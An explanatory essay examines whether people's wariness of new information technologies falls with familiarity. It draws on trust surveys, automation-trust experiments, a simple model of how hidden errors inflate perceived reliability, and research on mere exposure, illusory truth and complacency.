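# How public scepticism toward new information technologies changes with familiarity

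## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The polling firm YouGov found that by 2014 about two thirds of people in Britain trusted Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, to be accurate. Over roughly the same years, trust in online information as a whole fell. Jeffrey Cole reports in *Trust in online information* that 58% of American internet users found most or all of it reliable in a first survey around 2000, but only 25% did by 2020.

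A popular belief is that people distrust a new information technology at first and stop doubting it once they are used to it. This fits Wikipedia much better than it fits the web. The weak form of the belief is that wariness falls as people get used to a technology, and the strong form is that it falls regardless of how reliable the technology is. If the strong form is true, users would become less wary even of a source that is wrong one time in three, though perhaps more slowly than with one that is wrong one time in a hundred. If only the weak form is true, doubt may fade simply because people learn that the technology works.

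Ideas similar to the weak form appear in academic work. William Dutton and A. Shepherd used British survey data in 2006 to argue that experience of the internet influences trust in it, in ways that depend on a person's education. Dutton summarises the article in a webcast for the Oxford Internet Institute. Earlier, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann connected the making of trust to familiarity, as Duenas-Cid and Calzati (2023) recount in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*. Neither idea establishes whether familiarity works by teaching people how good a source is or merely by making the source ordinary, which is the main difference between the weak and strong forms.

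### The rival accounts

The most obvious rival explanation is that trust follows reliability. People try a source, notice how often it fails, and adjust their trust. They become less wary of good sources and more wary of bad ones. On this account, familiarity matters only because people need time to collect the evidence.

Alternatively, trust may start high and fall. Newcomers may believe too much, either because early enthusiasts are hopeful or because nobody has yet learned to exploit the new medium. Cole was surprised that so many Americans in the first survey trusted most online information, and attributes some of that trust to the optimism of the period.

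Alternatively, trust may have little to do with the technology and instead follow politics and the general mood. Cole ties the American decline partly to election campaigns and the collapse of newspapers. Garrido and Marina (2008), in *Exploring Trust on Internet*, analysed a Spanish survey and concluded that trust in the internet develops within a society's institutions and does not depend on people's demographic characteristics. If that is right, people who lose trust in their country's parliament and press might also lose trust in its search engines, however well they work.

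These accounts do not exclude one another. Each could be right about a different technology, or about the same technology in a different decade.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

A weather app illustrates the basic terms. Suppose it predicts every evening whether the next day will be dry, and is right nine days in ten. That share, 0.9, is the app's reliability, *r*. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the forecast will be right, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the umbrella at home. Wariness, or scepticism, is the expectation that the forecast may be wrong, strong enough that the user looks out of the window or checks a second app. Trust is well placed, or "calibrated" in the research literature, when it rises and falls with reliability. If the app is right only six days in ten every April, a user with calibrated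 trust expects less of it that month.

People may rely on a technology they say they distrust, or choose not to rely on one they trust. For example, someone who tells a pollster that weather forecasters are hopeless may still leave their umbrella at home when the forecast is dry. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure trust or reliance. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. They chose not to count how often students accepted its suggestions, partly because they considered acceptance a behaviour and trust an attitude.

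In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) thinks behaviour is often better evidence of trust than what people tell pollsters. People say they distrust companies and professions but go on using what these provide. Nearly everyone drinks tap water, for example. Those who seriously mistrust it boil it or buy bottled water, which suggests to O'Neill that the rest trust their water company more than they admit. She allows that the inference fails where people have no alternative, because their actions are then poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. One could add that it is also weaker where the alternative is inconvenient, since a person who acts on the first search result may trust it or may just be in a hurry.

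Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" in any of these cases involving a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner relies on it and feels disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. On an influential view, reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust. Research on technology mostly uses a less demanding notion. As Duenas-Cid and Calzati explain, people cannot infer intentions from a technology, so trust in it concerns its ability to deliver the expected results, and moral worries apply instead to whoever makes or runs it. Reliability is therefore a fair stand-in for trustworthiness when the question is whether an encyclopedia entry or a chatbot's answer is correct, but a worse one when the question is whether the company behind the chatbot is honest.

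### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust is easily confused with trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing being judged rather than an attitude towards them. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill complains that public debate contains plenty of evidence about whom people trust but very little about who deserves trust. This is partly because a pollster can inexpensively find out how many people trust doctors, while finding out how trustworthy doctors are is much harder, especially since untrustworthy people try to hide it. Trustworthiness also can't be inferred from trust. O'Neill illustrates this by rejecting the advertiser's argument that fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

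A rise or fall in trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. She argues in the Reith Lectures that "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." In her view, people get there by questioning a source, going back to it, and seeing how its claims hold up.

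This is demanding, as O'Neill admits, and nobody can do it for every source they use. It also raises a problem for the popular belief. People who stop checking a source because they are used to it may look the same for years as people who stop because they have checked it often and it was right, though only the second group's wariness has served its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that its object really is trustworthy. A user who believes an accurate weather app purely out of habit has well-grounded but unjustified trust, which does no harm until the app gets worse.

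### What evidence could decide

The accounts make different predictions about how people's wariness of a source changes as they keep using it, and the differences depend on the kind of source.

| Account | Accurate source | Inaccurate source | Source that gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong form | Wariness falls | Wariness falls | Wariness falls |
| Trust follows reliability | Wariness falls | Wariness stays or grows | Wariness grows |
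| Trust starts high and falls | Wariness grows | Wariness grows | Wariness grows |
| Trust follows politics and mood | Depends on outside events | Depends on outside events | Depends on outside events |

The weak form has no row because it predicts only that wariness usually falls and makes no claim about reliability. The first column shows why so much familiar evidence is useless for testing the strong form. Both the strong form and its main rival predict that people will come to trust a technology that works. Their predictions differ only for sources that are inaccurate or deteriorating. Researchers can identify such sources only by measuring reliability, so a trust survey alone, however large, cannot test the strong form.

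Experimenters can also set a tool's reliability themselves. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a large experiment on search tools that write an answer instead of listing pages. Some participants saw valid reference links and others saw invented ones.

That design shows how far trust responds to quality at one moment, but not what happens to that response after months of use, which is what the strong form predicts. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on cybersecurity policy, notes that most earlier work also measured trust in AI in a static setting. A full test would give people sources of different known reliability to use for a long time, and measure trust and reliance along the way.

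Most of the available evidence is weaker than that in several ways. One concerns who answers the questions. A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it can show individuals changing their minds. Shah and colleagues ran a small one, asking 71 students the same questions about trust before a lecture on Copilot, at the end of it, and after a ten-day project. Average trust rose. But the lecture also taught the students how such tools work and showed them what Copilot could do, so the first rise combines the effects of experience and instruction. Ten days is also a short time to get used to a new tool.

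Panel studies tend to lose more participants the longer they run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversation with AI characters, and about a year later got answers from 439 of them, or 37%. Of those, 108 had given up chatbots altogether. The study was about well-being and applied a statistical correction for the losses. In a study of trust, if disappointed users are the ones who stop answering, the remaining panel will look more trusting than the original group became.

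A repeated cross-section avoids this by putting the same question to a new sample each time, but it shows change only in the population, not in individuals. The Oxford Internet Surveys of Britain work this way, according to notes on a talk by Dutton in the Open Rights Group's *Parliament and the Internet*. The Oxford Internet Institute (2014) reports that British people's average rating of the reliability of information on the internet rose from 3.1 out of 5 in 2003 to 3.5 in 2011. This looks like modest support for the weak form, but the largest step, from 3.3 in 2007 to 3.6 in 2009, came when the researchers replaced a ten-point scale with a five-point one.

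Comparisons between users and non-users are subject to selection effects. In the 2011 British survey, internet users rated online information at 3.5 to 3.7, while non-users rated it at 2.9. Experience may have raised users' trust, or people who already thought well of the internet may have been more likely to go online. Both groups rated television about the same, so users were not simply more trusting in general, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Users were also disproportionately young, well educated and wealthy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet users are very positive about technology* (2013).

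Studies of AI have the same difficulty. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, found that people who trusted generative AI more also used it more often. The standardised coefficient was 0.31 after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, where 0 would mean no association. Because everyone answered only once, this result can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found a similar link among university students and raises the possibility that the influence runs both ways.

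Adoption also changes who the users are. In Britain, internet use in the lowest income group rose from 43% to 58% between 2011 and 2013, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OxIS 2013* (2014), and in 2013 only 44% of non-users thought technology makes things better, against 79% of users. If 70 of the first 100 users trust a source and 40 of the next 100 do, the share of users who trust it drops from 70% to 55% although nobody has changed their mind. Cole suggests that something like this may explain the early part of the American decline. A survey of the whole population, users and non-users together, largely avoids this problem because people who go online were already part of the population.

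The technology itself also usually changes while people get used to it. The web of 2020 was very different from the web of 1999. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 and found trust and distrust in generative AI nearly balanced, with shifts around major model releases. A user who trusts a chatbot more in its third year may have grown careless, or may have noticed that the chatbot has improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of the chatbot's accuracy over the same period.

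### Accurate, unbiased, or good for society

Headlines about trust in a technology tend to merge three different questions: whether it is accurate, whether it is unbiased and whether it is good for society. Someone can believe that every page a search engine finds is correct and still suspect that the order of the pages favours advertisers. Someone else can think search engines are accurate and unbiased but regret their effect on newspapers.

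Answers to different questions about the same technology need not move together. Among British internet users, the share who complained of too much immoral material online fell from 48% to 41% between 2007 and 2013, while the share who said that email takes up too much time rose from 18% to 30%. The choice of question could therefore make people seem to be growing either more or less sceptical of the internet. The share of British people who agreed that computers and the internet threaten privacy fell from 59% in 2007 to 37% in 2009, then rose to 44% in 2011, while the rated reliability of online information hardly changed between 2009 and 2011.

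Of the three questions, the one about accuracy is the one that matters for the claim about familiarity, because only its results can be compared with a measured share of correct answers. Search Engine Land's *Center For The Digital Future* reports a question of this kind. The share of American users who called most or all search-engine information reliable and accurate fell from 62% in 2006 to 51% in a later survey. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) relies mainly on a question about whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". A company could score lower on that question because of its treatment of artists or its electricity use, even in a year when its answers became more accurate.

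## How users learn from the errors they notice

Someone who has used a weather app for a year has learned how accurate it is in many small steps. The user starts with some expectation of how often the app is right. If the user finds out whether a forecast was right, they revise that expectation before the next one.

Users of a weather app nearly always find out when a forecast was wrong, because they see the actual weather. But a wrong date for a medieval battle looks just like a right one, so someone who looks it up almost never notices the error. Unless they later come across a different date, the error doesn't affect what they think of the source.

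*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people who work with automated machinery, such as pilots and plant operators, and describes trust as part of a loop. Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, relying on it lets them see how it performs, and what they see changes their trust. But people don't use a machine they distrust, so they may never learn that it is good. They may also monitor a machine less closely once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

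Lee and See describe three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. A user might trust a weather app because its forecasts have come true, because it uses a good meteorological model, or because its makers set out to forecast the weather rather than to sell products. The errors users notice bear mainly on performance. Newcomers have no record of performance to go on, but they may know the purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators began with high trust because they had read a description of what a system was for, so new users are not necessarily wary.

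*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013, divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Zhang and colleagues summarise dispositional trust as a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which differs with culture, age and gender. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and the user's state at the time, and learned trust depends on what the user knows about the system and has experienced with it. The popular belief about familiarity concerns learned trust, whereas differences in dispositional trust can produce selection effects.

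### A simple model of hidden errors

A small calculation illustrates how much depends on whether users see the errors. It is not a finding about real users. Suppose a source has reliability *r*, its users notice a share *d* of its errors, and they count every error they miss as a success. If the source is right 70% of the time, it makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers. A user who notices 5% of them sees 15 errors, and so thinks the source was right 985 times. In general, perceived reliability tends towards

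1 − (1 − *r*)*d*.

The formula gives the long-run value but not how quickly a wary user reaches it. A Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, can describe how the user's expectation changes along the way. A Beta(5,5) prior means the user begins as if they had already seen the source be right five times and wrong five times, and so expects it to be right half the time. Each apparent success adds one to the first number, and each noticed error adds one to the second. The expected reliability is the first number divided by the sum of the two. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution to model a person's trust in a robot after each task.

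| Reliability *r* | Noticed share *d* | Expected after 10 uses | Expected after 100 uses | Perceived in the long run | Uses until the user expects 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.955 | 73 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 | Never |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 42 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 48 |

These are averages, and a particular user could be lucky or unlucky. When users notice most errors, they can easily distinguish the two sources, and the strong form of the popular belief is false. They become less wary of both sources because they expected so little at first, but they stay much warier of the bad one. When errors are hidden, users end up trusting both sources almost completely, as the strong form predicts, although one is wrong six times as often as the other. The perceived difference between two sources is their true difference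 multiplied by *d*, so users here perceive a difference of 25 percentage points as only 1.25.

Suppose a user stops checking a source once they expect it to be right 90% of the time. The last column shows that, oddly, they would stop checking the bad source with hidden errors sooner (after 48 uses) than the good source with visible errors (after 73).

All this assumes that users count an answer as right unless they learn otherwise. A more careful user would ignore any answer whose outcome they never learned. If such a user learned whether a random 5% of answers were right, their expectation would approach the true 0.70, but very slowly. After 100 uses they would have only five outcomes and would expect about 0.57, so they would still be wary. The strong form therefore requires both hidden errors and people who don't notice how little evidence they have. That seems plausible for most people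 using a search engine on a busy day, but the calculation can't establish it.

### Drivers whose cars malfunction

The model's prediction for visible errors is easier to test. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues studied trust in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a set time gap behind the car in front. Fifteen students who had never used it drove a simulator on ten days, with five minutes of automated driving each day. The system always worked for one group, malfunctioned on five of the ten days, in random order, for another, and malfunctioned every day for the third. The malfunctions were easy to notice because the car suddenly accelerated once it passed 50 miles per hour.

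Trust rose only in the group whose system worked. Most of the rise came from about the fourth day, and trust settled by the seventh. The other two groups mostly rated their trust as "moderate" throughout. This counts against the strong form, since ten days of growing familiarity with a faulty system didn't make people trust it more.

However, it only partly supports the rival view that trust follows reliability. A driver with the Beta(5,5) prior who treated each day as one observation would end up expecting the system to work 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on the group. The first two numbers fit the ratings reasonably well. The third doesn't, because drivers whose system failed every day still trusted it about as much as those whose system failed on half the days. Kazi and colleagues call this level of trust inappropriate. The groups were also very small, and their ratings differed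 significantly only on the seventh day, between drivers whose system always worked and those whose system always failed.

The drivers' explanations suggest one reason why trust didn't fall further. Each day they drew a diagram of how the system worked, and a third of the diagrams included an anti-crash function, although the manual warned that the car had none. After collisions, drivers wrote in their diaries that this function was malfunctioning. They had noticed the error but blamed it on a feature that didn't exist, which may have left their opinion of the cruise control intact. So people learn about a source from an error they notice only if they attribute it to the right cause.

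Kazi and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from an on-road study by Rudin-Brown and Parker, in which drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more after using it, even though it had malfunctioned. The study was short, and the drivers might have become warier with more time.

A single malfunction in an otherwise good system has a much briefer effect. Thirty-one people rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the automation failed once, halfway through, when the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre, they trusted the car about as much as the people who had seen no malfunction did.

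In a follow-up with 47 people, some learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and went through one in practice. When a real malfunction came, their trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, while it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without this preparation. The preparation did not significantly reduce trust at the start. With only 11 or 12 people in each of these groups, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it makes sense that people learn little from a failure they expect.

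The quick recovery also shows a weakness of the Beta model, in which every failure counts permanently. Real users seem to give more weight to recent events. Lee and See report that trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Trust usually falls faster than it rises. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which people rated their trust in an automated pump after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. Lee and See likewise conclude that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it.

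It is partly rational for users to lose more trust after an error than they gain after a success, although it can look irrational. If they already expect a source to succeed, another success gives them little new information. Suppose a user's Beta counts are 90 successes and 10 failures, so they expect the source to succeed with probability 0.90. One more success raises this to 0.901, while one more failure lowers it to 0.891. The failure changes trust nine times as much, even though the user gives both events the same weight.

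People may well overreact beyond this, and *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* allows for it by weighting successes and failures separately. Suppose a noticed failure counts five times as much as a success. If errors are visible, the user eventually expects the source that is right 95% of the time to be right only 81% of the time, and the one that is right 70% of the time to be right only 35% of the time. If users notice just 5% of errors, they expect 99% and 93% from the same two sources. Judging failures harshly therefore does little to protect users from a source whose failures they rarely notice, and it makes them too suspicious of a good source whose failures are easy to see.

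### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of excessive suspicion. In its first experiment, 361 people predicted how well business school students had done from their application data. Participants could earn a dollar for each accurate prediction out of ten, and had to choose in advance whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would count. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, and others did both or neither.

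People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Those who had seen only the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's. Rejecting the model cost them money, because their own predictions earned an average of $1.38 and the model's would have earned $1.78.

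Dietvorst and colleagues got the same basic result in three further experiments that varied what people saw, including one where the alternative to the model was another person's predictions. Across all five of their experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in one of the four comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

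Part of the fall in confidence is a reasonable correction rather than a bias. In one experiment, people and a model ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People who had not seen the model's predictions expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed 6. Those who had seen its predictions expected about 15, which was more accurate but still far too optimistic. They went wrong in comparing the model with the alternative, because they became less willing to use the model even though the alternative was worse.

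People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. It measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes their answer to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 45%.

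Logg and colleagues gave everyone in a given experiment the same advice, an average of other people's estimates, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if told it came from an algorithm and 30% if told it came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predictions of pop chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of whether someone would find a stranger attractive. When participants could choose an adviser, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

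The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier experiments who had seen no predictions also chose the model more often than the human. People favour an algorithm when they have not seen it err, especially if the alternative is a stranger's opinion. This preference weakens when the alternative is their own judgement, or when they are experts. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People become averse to an algorithm once they have seen it err, though Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people still preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems after seeing it make mistakes.

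Many participants in these experiments began with high expectations rather than distrust, contrary to the popular belief, and became warier as soon as they could see results. The experiments didn't follow anyone through months of use, so they don't show where trust would have ended up. But the Beta(5,5) user, who starts at 50%, is probably more suspicious than many real newcomers.

### What the model leaves out

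The noticed share *d* can vary for the same source, depending partly on what else the user is doing. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many more. Doing the job by hand for ten minutes made people better at catching later failures. If trust leads people to check less, *d* falls as trust rises, and habit could lower it further even without evidence that the source is accurate. Researchers can also raise *d* by telling people whether each answer was right, as some experiments with AI assistants do.

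Users also differ in knowledge. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at once, while a patient may never find out. Temperament matters too. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%, the reverse of what one might expect. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but that is speculative.

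The formula also counts every error equally. A misspelt street name reduces *r* as much as a wrong drug dose, yet a user should tolerate far more misspellings. People may also fail to notice serious errors. A bad investment tip may lose money for years before anyone traces the loss to it.

A small but unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, according to Lee and See. This is presumably because people can correct for a constant error, such as a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Users can also trust some parts of a system more than others. Plant operators who saw one automatic controller fail trusted it less, but did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Someone could similarly trust a chatbot's recipes but check its arithmetic.

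Finally, *r* changes when a company updates its product or when the world changes. Lee and See report that early experience has a lasting effect, because trust is more resilient when a system starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and improves. The Beta model gives a similar result. Suppose a source answers 95% of a user's first 100 questions correctly and 70% of the next 100. If the user notices 90% of its errors, their expectation falls too slowly, from 0.91 to 0.83. If they notice 5%, their expectation rises from 0.95 to 0.97 even though the source has got worse.

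## How familiarity lowers caution without evidence of accuracy

In the model of hidden errors, people change their minds about a source only because of its results, even if they miss many of them. In practice, people may also become less wary for reasons that have little to do with results. The source may start to feel familiar, or its statements may sound true because people have heard them before. People may also stop checking it, or lose the ability to do without it. Psychologists have studied some of these processes for decades, mostly with nonsense words, trivia and simulated cockpits rather than encyclopedias or chatbots.

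### Mere exposure and liking

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, hypothesises that seeing something repeatedly is enough to make people like it more. He illustrates this with a news story about a student who, in 1967, attended a speech class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly.

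To test this, Zajonc had 72 people look at nonsense words for about two seconds at a time and pronounce them. Some words appeared once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The participants then learned that these were Turkish adjectives and guessed how good or bad each one's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. They also rated two words they had never seen. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so pleasant-sounding words could not explain the result. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The same was true of 11 of 12 Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and of 9 of 12 photographs of men's faces.

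Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from five to ten added about as much as going from one to two. Zajonc uses this to explain why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. If someone has already encountered a word a thousand times, ten more encounters add only about 1% to their total exposure.

Zajonc suggests that people are apprehensive about new things and that their apprehension fades if nothing bad happens. In one experiment, people's skin response to a nonsense word, a sign of arousal, levelled off after seven or eight showings. The same theory predicts that people will avoid a thing more if each encounter ends badly, so it doesn't imply that users will grow to like a search engine whose results repeatedly embarrass them.

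Researchers who pooled 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises with exposure, levels off and then falls, at least for things people see rather than hear. It is hard to say how many exposures it takes to reach the peak, because liking also depends on how often people see the alternatives. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these characters 0.77 on average if the other characters had appeared three times, but only −0.02 if some others had appeared 243 times. When they varied relative and absolute exposure separately in their own experiment, relative exposure increased liking and absolute exposure had no significant effect.

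Some of the original results may not be reliable. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. None found that people liked faces more after seeing them more often. Zajonc's results were also least consistent for faces.

Even where mere exposure has a real effect, it increases liking, which is different from trust in accuracy. People can come to like a nonsense word, for example, though it makes no claim that could be right or wrong. Someone can also grow fond of a weather app and still take an umbrella when it forecasts sun. Mere exposure could plausibly explain why people feel less uneasy about a new technology after their first few uses. It doesn't explain well why trust keeps rising for years, because by then another exposure adds almost nothing.

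### Repeated statements seem truer

Repetition affects belief more directly than it affects trust. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students three times, at two-week intervals, how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true. Some statements appeared every time. The students' belief in these rose, whether they were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") or false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Their belief in the other statements didn't change.

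People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average difference between repeated and new statements was about half a standard deviation. In their first experiment, people read 50 trivia statements between one and nine times each and rated how interesting they were. A week later, the 51 people in the final sample rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.49 for statements they had seen before and 3.76 for new ones. In a second experiment with up to 27 repetitions, belief still rose with repetition, but the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement.

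The usual explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth. They have some reason to, since true statements are often the ones they have met before. People also find statements more believable in a font that is easy to read, even without repetition.

Knowing that a claim is false gives people little protection against the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition made people more inclined to believe that the leopard is the fastest land animal, although this contradicted what they already knew. Repetition even raised truth ratings for the claim that the earth is a perfect square. These higher ratings don't mean that people were persuaded the claims were true.

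Repetition can also backfire. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, people read a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition usually increases belief, but it also made some of these readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and that suspicion reduced their belief.

All of these experiments measured belief in a statement, which is different from trust in its source. The effect occurs even when people learn that the source is unreliable, so they can distrust a website and still come to believe what they read there. And someone who believes the claim about the capybara won't necessarily expect the website's next claim to be right.

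Belief in a claim could still lead indirectly to trust in its source. If a reader sees the capybara claim on one website and later finds it on another that copied it, the claim may sound right partly because of the first reading. The reader may then credit both websites with being accurate, and the error would improve their reputations. Advertising could build trust more directly, because the repeated claim can be about the source itself, as in "this is the most accurate assistant". Both possibilities are conjectures, since none of these experiments measured what people thought of the source afterwards.

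### Complacency

Aviation researchers use "complacency" to mean failing to stay vigilant because one assumes, without good reason, that a system is working properly. The term describes behaviour, unlike the mere-exposure effect, which is about feelings. A pilot may stop checking a gauge without deciding that the autopilot deserves more trust.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 people a computer flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the automation missed. For some people the automation always caught 14 of the 16, for others it always caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.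 Everyone knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

The groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later period. People whose automation varied were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while people whose automation was constant continued to catch far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-automation group then improved, but still did worse than the others.

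The rarity of failures made no significant difference to complacency here, although it is often given as the cause. People whose automation missed seven of every 16 malfunctions were about as poor at catching the missed ones as people whose automation missed two. Their inattention is therefore hard to defend as a sensible use of limited time, because a system that misses almost half of all malfunctions clearly needs watching. However, both failure rates are much higher than those of real cockpit systems, and rarity could matter more when a system fails only once in a thousand times.

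Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Those using automation with constant reliability became substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes, but only when they also had other tasks. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts become complacent too, and that practice alone does not prevent it.

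A more recent experiment measured trust and attention in 55 drivers in Japan, who spent 15 minutes supervising a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. Beforehand, each driver received either minimal instructions, an explanation of how the system worked, or an explanation focused on its limits. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 58.5 to 68.0 with minimal instructions, from 50.7 to 64.0 with the explanation of how the system worked, and from 52.3 to 71.8 with the explanation of its limits. The differences between these increases weren't statistically significant, but explaining the system's limits didn't stop trust from growing.

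Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. This is consistent with complacency, but drivers reported mind-wandering only once, at the end, so growing trust may have let their attention drift, or inattentive drivers may have missed reasons for doubt. Almost all of the increase in trust also came before the 15-minute drive, during the briefing and a short practice run. The final trust rating followed an emergency in which the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope, which may have offset some trust gained during the drive. Because the system otherwise worked as described, the increase in trust may have been reasonable.

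People can also keep inattentive habits after they stop using the system that produced them. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they went back to steering themselves.

### How less checking feeds trust

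If participants in the 1992 experiment missed a malfunction, the simulator silently corrected it after ten seconds. Participants who were looking elsewhere would never have known about the failure, so they would have missed evidence that might have made them more attentive.

The same thing can happen with a source of information. The noticed share *d* was fixed in the formula for perceived reliability, but it depends on how often users check. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time, checking a wrong answer exposes the error 90% of the time, and 2% of unchecked errors come to light anyway. As before, users count every answer as right unless they learn otherwise.

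| Share of answers the user checks | Noticed share *d* | Perceived reliability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.98 |

A user who checks every answer sees that the source is mediocre and has good reason to keep checking. A user who checks only half of the answers, perhaps because they are busy, misses some of the errors and thinks the source is fairly good. If they then check only one answer in five, they notice even fewer errors, so the source appears to improve, which seems to justify checking even less. They eventually think it is right 98% of the time.

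Small differences in initial caution can therefore become large ones. Mere exposure may only slightly reduce a newcomer's unease, but that could be enough to make them skip some early checks. If they then count the unchecked answers as correct, their trust could grow and lead them to check even less. A more careful user, who didn't treat unchecked answers as evidence of accuracy, would avoid this.

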